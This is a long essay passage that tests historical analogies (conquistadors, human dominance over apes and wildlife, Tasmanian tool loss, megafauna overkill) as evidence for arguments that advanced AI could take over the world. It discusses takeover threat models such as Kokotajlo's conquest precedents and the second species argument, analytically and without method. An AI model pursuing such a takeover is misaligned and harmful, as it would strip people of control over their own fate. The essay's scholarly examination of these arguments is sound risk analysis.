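# Technology and human dominance: what the history of displaced species and peoples implies for advanced AI

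## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Many people who write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on two historical claims. One is that human decisions determine where many other animals live and whether they survive, even though those animals are stronger and faster than humans. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich attribute this to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of people who live and work in societies.

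The other claim is that small groups of people with better equipment have conquered societies many times their size. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, but by 1521 Cortés and his local allies had taken its capital. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared this conquest with two others in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

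Some writers infer from human control over animals that AI systems more capable than humans would control our fate, an argument set out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. Kokotajlo infers from the conquests that a small AI could take over the world more easily than people tend to assume. Whether either forecast follows depends on what caused the past outcomes. Better tools may have decided them, or tools may have played only a minor part compared with disease, numbers and local quarrels.

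### How far human dominance extends

One measure of human dominance is biomass, the combined mass of all living members of a group, which can be used to compare animals as different as bats and elephants. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimate that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million. They put all wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes (95% confidence interval 13 to 38 million) and wild marine mammals at about 40 million (20 to 80 million). Wild land mammals together weigh about as much as domestic dogs and roughly half as much as domestic pigs.

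Nobody has counted most of these wild animals. The team found global population reports for 392 land species, about 6% of the total, and used them to build a machine-learning model that estimated the numbers of another 4,413. The reported species make up a little over half of the estimated mass, and the rest comes from the model's estimates.

Santini and colleagues challenged this result, using local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten species account for about 85% of that mass, and that the method implies populations far larger than most specialists accept. The dispute matters little here, because even if the critics' 55 million tonnes were added to the whole of the original estimate, wild land mammals would still total less than 80 million tonnes, compared with more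 than a billion for humans and their livestock.

Much of the imbalance is recent. A later study from the same laboratory traced mammal biomass back to 1850, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives its estimates:

| Mammals | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |
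| Wild, in the sea | about 130 | about 40 |
| Wild, on land | about 70 | about 20 |

The 1850 figure for land is the 200 million tonnes for all wild mammals minus the 130 million in the sea. Humans and their animals already outweighed the wild mammals on land nearly three to one in 1850, so much of the change happened before the table begins.

A species' total weight is also an imperfect guide to how much control it has over others. Cattle, at about 420 million tonnes, outweigh humanity but control nobody. The white-tailed deer has the largest total mass of any wild land mammal. Its North American population has recovered to roughly its level before European colonisation, and Greenspoon and colleagues think that several deer species have benefited from the decline of predators such as the wolf. A species can therefore multiply or nearly vanish in a world that humans run, and biomass figures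 show which happened but not why.

### Dominance, displacement, lead and diffusion

*Dominance* is one group's power to decide whether another survives, and where and how it lives, even if the dominant group never uses that power. Industrial whalers reduced great whale populations, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Restrictions on hunting began in the 1960s, and a full ban on commercial hunting followed in 1986. Humans were dominant over the whales throughout, because the whales had no say in either the hunting or the ban.

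*Displacement* is one group's loss of territory, numbers or independence as another expands, through killing, absorption, disease or competition. A group can be displaced without losing a war. Cortés's local allies fought on the winning side in 1521, but according to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. Dominance and displacement often go together, but not always. Domesticated mammals are under complete human control, yet their total mass has grown about fivefold since 1850.

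A *technological lead* is the possession of tools, weapons or techniques that a rival lacks and cannot yet make, buy or counter. The Spanish had such a lead in Mexico and Peru, where steel armour, horses and gunpowder were all new. A lead can end when the rival becomes able to do any one of these three things. People who cannot cast a cannon may be able to buy one or, failing that, may learn to fight on ground where cannon are useless.

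*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to groups that did not invent it, and it shortens the inventors' lead. Gunpowder, for example, began in China but had spread widely by the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo points out for AI Impacts that Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean at that time, fought several battles against enemies with more cannon and powder than he had.

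### Four ways a technology helps a group expand

A superior technology can help a group expand by killing rivals, as weapons do, but also by feeding more people, moving them, or organising them.

Whaling is a clear example of such killing. The total mass of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 90 million tonnes since 1850, and the Weizmann Institute of Science attributes the collapse to industrial hunting. Weapons can act within a season or even an afternoon.

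An advantage in food production displaces others more slowly and doesn't require hostile intent. A group that gets more calories from the same land can raise more children, and its growing population may displace its neighbours. Since 1850 the biomass of humans has risen by roughly 700% and that of domesticated animals by roughly 400%. These people and animals need fields and pasture, and much of that land once fed other species.

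Transport determines where a group can use its people and weapons. The Weizmann paper *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* measures movement by multiplying a group's total mass by the distance it travels in a year. By that measure, humans now move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined, and cars and motorcycles account for about 65% of the human share. According to the paper, the Serengeti migration of more than a million wildebeest, gazelles and zebras is comparable to the travel for one World Cup. Ships and vehicles also carry things their owners didn't intend to bring, such as smallpox.

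Tools that organise people, such as writing, maps, accounts and chains of command, may matter most, though they don't appear in a biomass table. A whaling fleet needed charts, contracts and a market for oil as well as harpoons. One objection to the second species argument, recorded by AI Impacts, is that humans plausibly owe their position less to individual cognitive ability than to their capacity to communicate and to store information in culture and artifacts.

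In practice these effects occur together, so an episode can look like a victory won by weapons when food or ships were the main cause. The combination also affects how technology spreads, because some parts take much longer to acquire than others. A musket can change hands in an afternoon, but a system of farming or a working tax office takes years, and sometimes generations, to build.

### How an argument from analogy works

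Carrying any of this history over to AI takes an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form:

1. Two things, *S* and *T*, resemble each other in ways we already know about.
2. Besides these resemblances, *S* has a property *Q*.
3. So it is plausible that *Q*, or something close to it, belongs to *T* as well.

Philosophers call *S* the source and *T* the target. Here the source is a past episode, such as the relation between humans and whales, and the target is the relation between future AI systems and humans. The known similarity is that one party far exceeds the other in some capacity. *Q* is the outcome that the more capable party ends up dominant. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument's strength depends on how much they support the conclusion.

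We can't judge the strength of an argument from analogy by counting similarities, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed with an example about swans. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. In both cases, each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that congruent line segments do too, because this formal resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

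The swan argument doesn't identify a cause. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations in an analogy, the resemblances between source and target, from the "vertical" relations, which connect features within the source or within the target. On her account, a good argument from analogy needs a causal vertical relation. The shared feature must be causally tied to the outcome in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. She also required that no essential property or cause in the source has been shown to be missing from the target.

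The lesson of the conquest of Mexico for a future party with better technology depends on why the Spanish won. If steel and gunpowder decided it, a party with a comparable lead resembles the Spanish in the relevant way. If smallpox decided it, and the Spanish would have failed without the epidemic, a party with better tools but no epidemic would lack the decisive advantage, however closely it resembled Cortés in other ways. The inference is about as strong as the causal link between the shared advantage and the victory, and more similarities don't make up for a weak link.

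The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's causal condition somewhat too strict, because analogies also work in mathematics, which involves no causation, and because a strong statistical pattern can support an inference before anyone knows the mechanism. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew that metal points attract the fluid, guessed in 1749 that they would attract lightning too, and asked for an experiment. Franklin's guess could be tested, but nobody can safely try out an AI takeover to see whether the analogy holds, so the argument depends more on the causal explanation.

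A bolder conclusion also needs a stronger analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways in which the other planets resemble the Earth and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they have living inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it on the ground that we know almost nothing about the planetary properties that might matter. Both reactions are reasonable when the analogy is about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second species argument the most succinct case for AI risk, but also "very far from airtight logic". He values it as a prompt to take the danger seriously, which requires much less than showing that the danger is probable.

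More cases also help, provided that they share a cause. Eight conquests would form a strong pattern if a technological lead decided all of them, but not if each had a different cause.

### Four questions for every case

**How large was the lead?** Answering this means comparing what each side could do in the actual setting, which a list of equipment can easily miss. Kokotajlo wants to show that a moderate advantage can be enough, so his argument depends on the conquerors' advantage having been moderate. If the Spanish were overwhelmingly better armed, their victory is weaker evidence about an AI that is only somewhat ahead.

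**How fast could rivals copy it?** One species usually can't copy another's technology at all. Whales, for example, can't use harpoons. Human groups can take anywhere from months to centuries to copy each other, and that delay limits how long the holder has to exploit its lead. What the holder gains in that time, such as land or a captured treasury, may outlast the lead.

**What besides technology could explain expansion?** Disease, allies, civil war, climate and greater numbers are alternative explanations, but they can also combine with technology. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a group had a technological lead and failed to expand, or expanded without one, because these help separate technology's effect from the others. Where all these factors were present at once, historians have long disagreed about how much each contributed.

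**What happened to the losers?** Dominated species and peoples have met very different fates. The total mass of marine mammals has fallen to about 30% of its 1850 level, while domesticated mammals have multiplied. Defeated peoples have died out, merged with the victors, lived on as subjects, or kept part of their land and later won back more. An argument that AI would dominate humans doesn't establish which of these fates would follow. That depends on what the dominant party wants and whether it still needs the other side for anything.

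## Humans and the other great apes

Humans are great apes, as are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The human and chimpanzee lines separated some 6 million years ago, and people now decide whether the other great apes keep their forests. How humans gained such an enormous technological lead over them needs explaining.

One explanation for human dominance over the other great apes is individual intelligence. The human brain is roughly three times as large as theirs, so perhaps each person can work out things that a chimpanzee can't. The other explanation is *cumulative culture*, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what any one of them could invent. On this view, a person alone isn't especially powerful, and human dominance comes from what each generation inherits.

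Intelligence doesn't reliably make an animal dominant. The online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* opens with a reasonable point from a writer who claims no expertise: chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which kill them fairly often. The timing of human dominance also suggests that intelligence alone doesn't explain it. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and farming about 12,000. One participant quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That probably goes too far. Another participant replies that the earliest modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, using methods they had learned from each other.

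### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the two answers against each other. If humans just have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans evolved specifically to take part in a culture, children should be ahead mainly in learning from others, communicating and inferring others' intentions.

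The team gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from starting school. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two quantities was larger. In the social learning task, the subject watched a person solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried to solve it.

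| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children had no overall advantage at solving physical problems, and the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, the skill that cumulative culture most obviously depends on.

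There are several reasons for caution. The children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The demonstrators were human, which might have disadvantaged the apes, although the team reports that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign of this. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the tests. Either monkeys and apes are closer in ability than most people suppose, or the tests miss some real differences.

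Age matters more than any of these. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a two-year-old child's brain has years of growth ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that later improvement comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain. It does show that the skills for acquiring culture appear very early, before any general superiority is visible.

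### Explorers without local knowledge

Adults cut off from their own culture offer another kind of evidence. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of European explorers who got into trouble in places where hunter-gatherers lived comfortably. In one case, Robert Burke, William Wills and their companion John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in 1861, during an expedition across Australia, with their supplies running out. The local Yandruwandha people ate fish and a flour made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers ate nardoo too, but grew weaker on it, apparently because they didn't prepare it in the local way. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

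A single disaster can't prove much, and Henrich picked his cases because they ended badly. But these grown men had full-sized human brains and a strong reason to think hard, and in the weeks they had, they couldn't work out what local children learned from their parents.

### Henrich's model of skill and numbers

If human power depends on inherited knowledge, humans should also be able to lose that power. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modeled mathematically when this happens. Each generation has *N* learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up more skilled, through luck or experiment.

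The typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Individual results scatter around that typical result with a spread of β, following a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps:

1. The best of *N* people is, on average, β ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has a better best member, though each doubling of the group adds only the same fixed amount.
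2. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. The 0.577 (Euler's constant) appears because the long upper tail pulls the average above the most common result.
3. Subtracting the loss in step 2 from the gain in step 1 gives the change in average skill:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves if this is positive, which requires *N* to be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If a craft is hard to copy, with an α/β of 8, the threshold is e^7.423, or about 1,700 learners. With β set to 1, a group of 4,000 gains about 0.9 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 loses about 0.5. An easier craft with a ratio of 5 needs only about 83 learners, so the same 1,000 people would keep improving it. Small groups should therefore lose their most difficult techniques and keep the simple ones.

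Henrich had no measured values of α and β for any real tool, and the 8 here is only an illustration. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered the charge that such ratios are unrealistically high with the example of a master archer who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. He sets α at 120 and β at 20, a ratio of 6. In the model, the best of the 1,000 should score about 180 and can replace the master as a better teacher. The best in a class of ten should score only about 88, and the next class would start from there.

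The model also explains why a lone genius may make no lasting difference. Someone in a small group can reinvent a lost technique, but if too few people learn it, later generations copy it badly until it disappears again.

### The Tasmanian toolkit

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were learning any given skill, after leaving out children and older people and allowing for the division of labour between men and women. That is below the threshold in the example, but the mainland networks their ancestors had belonged to could have been well above it.

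The Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Mainland Aboriginal people, 200 km to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Archaeologists can trace how part of this difference developed. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools became somewhat finer. This fits a model in which simple skills survive and difficult ones decay.

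Fish bones also disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians refused the fish that Europeans offered them. This apparent loss of fishing used to be the most striking part of the story, but the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished at all. Henrich accepts this possibility and says his argument doesn't depend on the loss of fishing.

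Henrich's comparison of the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego suggests that the Tasmanians would have had a use for more elaborate equipment. The Fuegians lived further south in a similar climate and also hunted seals and birds, but they used bows, barbed spears and nets, and wore sewn skins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

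### The dispute over population size

The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2017), a critique first printed in 2006. He argues that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for what they had to do, so nothing had gone wrong in Tasmania. Because a difficult skill takes time to learn, people may in his view reasonably drop it when they change how they get their food.

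Henrich's reply was that a learner can't weigh the costs of making a boomerang if nobody on the island makes one. He also tested the climate explanation by counting the parts in each group's most complex food-getting tools, then working out what score its climate would predict. Climate accounted for half of the variation between groups. Three relatively isolated peoples fell well short of the prediction:

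| Group | Contact with the mainland | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | None for about 10,000 years | 27.4 | 7 |
| Tiwi, northern Australia | Very little | 14.6 | 6 |
| Yahgan, Tierra del Fuego | Through their neighbours | 35 | 23 |

The people of Groote Eylandt, another island off northern Australia, had the same climate score as the Tiwi but kept in contact with the mainland, and their tools were about as complex as predicted. The Andaman Islanders are harder to explain because their tools were more complex than predicted. Henrich suggests that they had contact with Asia, but admits that the evidence is thin. Overall, the evidence supports his view, though it comes from only a handful of islands.

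Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. According to them, Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. If so, the loss is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich, however, describes the boats as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled.

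Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In their simulations, group size has no effect on skill if people copy whatever is most common or learn only from a parent. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by showing that if some learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone in small societies seeks out the most skilled person. Studies of such societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, but some of the research that Vaesen and colleagues cite also finds that people later improve their skills by copying successful people, which makes the evidence more compatible with Henrich's model than its critics allow.

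Their survey of direct tests is more damaging to the population account. Eight studies had compared population size with at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a group's culture, and only two found that size mattered. Four of the others found a link only with environmental risk, the danger that food will run short. The two favourable studies didn't account for specialisation, which is common in large societies and gives individuals more time to master a difficult craft. Defenders of the population account have replied that the critics overlook evidence linking population size to rates of innovation. It is still unclear how much population size matters, and Tasmania is weak evidence that it does.

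### Why culture needs brains that can carry it

Vaesen and colleagues name population pressure, specialisation and environmental risk as the most obvious alternatives to population size for explaining differences in technology between human groups, though they see problems with all three and call for more research. None of the three involves a difference in intelligence, and Henrich explicitly assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. This suggests that brains alone can't explain how powerful a human group becomes.

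Culture alone can't explain the difference between humans and other apes either. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up around people and their tools, yet only about one attempt in ten succeeded after a demonstration. Under Henrich's formula, a difference like this could matter a great deal. A species that copied so poorly that α/β was 15 would need about 1.8 million learners in contact with one another to improve a skill, compared with about 1,700 at the ratio of 8 used in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, but the threshold does grow exponentially with the ratio, so a moderate improvement in brains could turn a species that keeps losing its discoveries into one that accumulates them.

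Other apes do have some culture. Henrich cites Carel van Schaik and colleagues, who found that groups of orangutans and chimpanzees have more learned behaviours when their members spend more time with animals outside their close family. Social life may also improve individual intelligence. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to zoo orangutans from two species. The Sumatran orangutans, whose species is more sociable in the wild, did better than the Bornean ones. The team proposes that evolution favoured better learners where there was more to learn from others, and that this made them better at solving problems alone. Two species can differ for many reasons, so the result is only suggestive.

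Among human ancestors, the same process may have reinforced itself. According to a summary of Henrich's book in the online discussion, learned ways of processing food allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, which could then hold more culture. If that is right, the contributions of brains and culture to human dominance can't be cleanly separated. Better brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, and most of humans' lead over other apes comes from that knowledge. An analogy between apes and AI therefore has to compare more than the intelligence of individuals.

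## Humans and the large animals

Most of the world's largest land animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years, many of them while every human still lived by hunting and gathering. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of land mammal whose adults averaged 1,000 kg or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. The 46 that died out include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Many large predators also died out, including the sabre-toothed cats and the dire wolf.

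*Megafauna* are large animals, commonly defined as those weighing 45 kg or more. The *overkill hypothesis* is the view that human hunting was the main cause of their extinction. In *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025) trace its modern form to the 1960s, when Paul Martin argued that people with specialised weapons quickly destroyed many species as they spread around the globe. The main rival explanation is climate change, and many researchers favour a mixture of the two. If Martin was right, the extinctions show that small bands with stone-tipped weapons could wipe out animals weighing several tonnes, but they tell us very little about technology if climate was responsible.

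### Where and when the animals disappeared

Svenning and colleagues give these dates and degrees of loss:

| Region | Main period of losses | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Near total |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | Severe |
| Northern Eurasia | At different times between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago | Intermediate |
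| Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia | Spread over a longer period | Moderate |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Total or nearly so among larger animals |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | Total or nearly so among larger animals |

Even Africa, which people often think of as having kept all its great beasts, lost an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog.

The species that survived also became rarer. Researchers can estimate the past size of an animal population from its genomes, because large populations preserve more genetic variety than small ones. Svenning and colleagues cite an analysis of 139 living large mammal species that found strong prehistoric declines in more than 90% of them and no significant increase in any. The declines began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the heaviest species declined most.

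### The case against climate

Svenning and colleagues set out what any explanation of the extinctions has to account for:

- The losses were worldwide, and no earlier extinction in the last 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals.
- They happened in every climate zone, mostly among species of temperate and tropical regions.
- Small land animals, sea creatures and plants lost very few species over the same period.
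- The victims came from many unrelated families and included giant birds and reptiles.
- On islands, smaller animals died out as well, though the largest ones there still fared worst.
- The dates differ from place to place by tens of thousands of years.

The remaining explanations for the loss of the large animals are climate change, humans or both. The losses were too spread out in time for a comet to explain them, and the disappearance of one habitat, such as the cold grassland where mammoths lived, can't explain deaths in the tropics.

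The climate changed sharply in this period, as it often had before. For about a million years, long cold periods have alternated with shorter warm ones, and Svenning and colleagues find little sign that the latest cycle was harsher than the others. Proboscideans (elephants and their extinct relatives) had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. They survived every earlier climate change before disappearing from both continents.

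Evidence from particular places also counts against climate as the cause of the extinctions. Some fungi grow on dung, and their spores settle in sediment, so the number of spores in each layer indicates how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. At several North American sites, the spores decline between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cooling known as the Younger Dryas. In Australia they decline about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady. Mastodon tusks, which record growth, indicate that mastodons matured earlier during their last thousand years, whereas hungry animals would have matured later. Horses died out in North America but have done well there since people brought them back.

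The spread of humans fits the pattern better. In regions that no earlier human relative had reached, all the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses were worst in those regions and lightest where humans and large animals had lived together longest. Svenning and colleagues report that global statistical studies consistently find that human expansion explains far more of the pattern than climate does.

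Svenning and colleagues' argument is much stronger against climate acting alone than against climate combined with hunting. Mammoths survived earlier warm periods, but without also facing skilled human hunters. A change in climate that would once have only reduced a population might have wiped it out when people were hunting the survivors. Svenning and colleagues reply that the global studies find little sign of such an interaction. But those studies depend on knowing when people arrived and when the last animals died, and researchers still dispute both dates in Australia, the Americas and several islands.

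### Why researchers still disagree

Stewart and colleagues reviewed 360 papers from across the field, published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 82 identified humans as the main cause, another 82 identified climate, and 71 proposed a mixture. Most of the rest identified no main cause.

Opinion on what caused the extinctions differs by discipline. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the last 2.6 million years, researchers blame climate in 31% of papers and humans in 15%. In ecology journals, they blame humans in 36% and climate in 17%. Archaeologists are the most cautious and don't name a main cause in 58% of their papers.

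Some of this disagreement comes from studying different animals in different places. Papers about Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate as the cause, while global studies overwhelmingly favour humans. Proboscideans, especially mammoths, have been studied more than any other group. Yet the woolly mammoth and woolly rhinoceros are only two of the 134 land mammals of 100 kg or more that are known to have died out. An explanation that fits a cold-adapted animal in Siberia may not fit a ground sloth in Brazil.

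By the same reasoning, a worldwide pattern doesn't show what happened to each species. In *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026) conclude that climate alone clearly can't explain the extinctions, but think climate and hunting together killed off some species. In South America, for example, forest replaced cold grassland as the climate warmed, and grazing animals disappeared from the same areas. Around the Great Lakes of North America, the open spruce woodland that mammoths and mastodons used was shrinking during the Younger Dryas.

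Counting papers shows that overkill isn't a settled fact, though it can't show who is right. The worldwide evidence makes a major human role in the extinctions very likely. Climate's contribution probably varied from species to species.

### How a few hunters could destroy a herd

Hunters can wipe out slow-breeding animals without killing them quickly. This weakens an old objection to overkill, that there were too few hunters to kill so many animals. Svenning and colleagues themselves reject the fastest version of the hypothesis, known as "blitzkrieg", because humans and large animals often lived in the same regions for thousands of years. Hunting sites in South America span about 10,000 years.

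Suppose that a herd of 10,000 mammoths would grow by 1% a year if left alone, and that hunters kill a further 3% each year. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year, so its size after *t* years is

N = 10,000 × 0.98^t

It is down to one animal when 0.98^t equals 1/10,000. Taking logarithms gives *t* = 9.21/0.0202, or about 460 years.

The hunters kill 300 mammoths in the first year. After a century, about 1,300 mammoths are left and the hunters kill about 40 a year, or 3%. Over the 460 years they kill about 15,000, an average of 33 a year. A species able to grow by 20% a year would keep growing despite a 3% loss, which is why hunting can remove the largest animals and leave rabbits unharmed.

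These rates are illustrative, and the outcome depends on the herd's growth rate staying the same and on hunters killing the same share of the herd each year. If the survivors had more food as their numbers fell and their growth rate rose to 3%, the decline would stop. If hunters instead killed 300 animals every year, the herd would be gone in about 41 years.

Hunters who ate only mammoth would have trouble killing 300 a year as mammoths became scarce. They would go hungry or leave, and the herd might recover. Hunters who could also live on elk and bison could stay and keep killing any mammoth they met. A mixed diet might therefore be more dangerous to the rarest prey than complete dependence on it. The hunters could drive mammoths extinct without intending to, and extinction as a side effect also matters in arguments about AI.

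### Clovis people and mammoths

Some of the most heated arguments are about whether the Clovis people regularly hunted mammoths. The Clovis people, who made distinctive grooved stone points, spread across North America about 13,000 years ago, around the time mammoths died out. Theirs is the earliest widespread culture known south of the ice sheets.

In December 2024, Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, estimated what one Clovis woman had eaten. They used measurements from the bones of her son, who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago, aged around 18 months. The method relies on isotopes, which are lighter and heavier forms of the same element. Animals have more heavy nitrogen in their bones than the animals or plants they eat. The team worked backwards from the child to his mother's food:

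1. The child's bones had an average nitrogen value of 9.3, in parts per thousand relative to a standard.
2. Breast milk raises this value in a nursing child, so the team subtracted 2 to get 7.3 for his mother.
3. A meat-eater's value is about 3.8 higher than that of its prey, which leaves 3.5 for her diet.

The team did the same with carbon, then calculated which mixtures of local animals would produce both values. Mammoth supplied an average of 35% to 39% of her protein, depending on which animals they included, plus or minus 12 to 15 percentage points. In one version of the calculation, elk supplied an equal share. Small mammals supplied about 4%.

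This evidence is about one woman, and the comparison included just two mammoths and two elk. It also can't show whether people killed the mammoths or found them dead, because the meat has the same isotopes either way. Chatters and colleagues say their result from a single individual has no direct bearing on what caused the extinctions across the Americas, though they suggest hunting may have contributed alongside climate.

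Potter and Chatters then led a much broader study, published in July 2026. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* reports that the team examined animal remains from 50 sites between Alaska and South America. They multiplied the number of animals of each species by the amount of food one animal would provide. By this measure, the largest plant-eaters supplied 83% to 88% of the food. Mammoths and ground sloths dominated the remains and rabbits and mice were scarce, even though the small animals were common in the landscape and the large ones were rare. Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths* (2026) adds that the sites contained throwing weapons and butchering tools but nothing suited to trapping small animals or processing plants.

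Large bones survive better than small ones, which could exaggerate the share of big animals in the diet. The team tested for this by raising the numbers of small animals in its analysis, and the largest plant-eaters still provided most of the food. The team also found that the extinctions moved south as people did. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals of Clovis country by 12,800 years ago, and South America's ground sloths about 11,600 years ago. Potter regards this as a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major cause, with climate change making the animals more vulnerable.

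That same month, the archaeologist Metin Eren and his colleagues published a review of all 15 North American sites where Clovis tools lie with the remains of proboscideans. They argue that nobody can tell from the remains whether people killed or scavenged these animals. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026), the scratches on Clovis points could come from hunting, butchery or being dropped on the ground. No one has found a Clovis point embedded in a proboscidean bone. Eren's team also suggests that the child's high nitrogen value came from his mother eating maggots, which are rich in heavy nitrogen. That is possible, but the explanation would also have to fit his carbon value.

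The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. In Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, Eren's co-author David Meltzer says that Clovis people probably did hunt mammoths, but that it would be odd if they never scavenged. He and Eren mainly argue that evidence from these sites can't prove regular hunting and so can't support the overkill hypothesis. Eren goes further, saying there is no definitive evidence that humans played any role in the extinction of North America's proboscideans.

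Other finds reduce the doubt but don't remove it. *Paleoamerican exploitation of extinct megafauna revealed through immunological blood residue* reports tests on 120 stone tools from North and South Carolina. Some Clovis points and scrapers carried traces of proboscidean blood, while later points carried traces of blood from horses and cattle-like animals but not proboscideans. The blood could also have come from butchering animals that were already dead. In *Late Pleistocene osseous projectile point from the Manis site, Washington*, Waters, Newell and colleagues (2023) identify a bone weapon point as evidence of mastodon hunting 13,900 years ago. If they are right, people in North America could kill proboscideans before Clovis, though one hunt doesn't show how often they did.

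Eren's criticism makes the Clovis sites weaker evidence of overkill, but it does not affect the worldwide pattern, which is based on the dates and sizes of the animals that died out. Even very heavy hunting might leave few clear traces. In the herd example, hunters killed about 33 mammoths a year, but only a tiny fraction of those skeletons would survive for archaeologists to find.

### The moa of New Zealand

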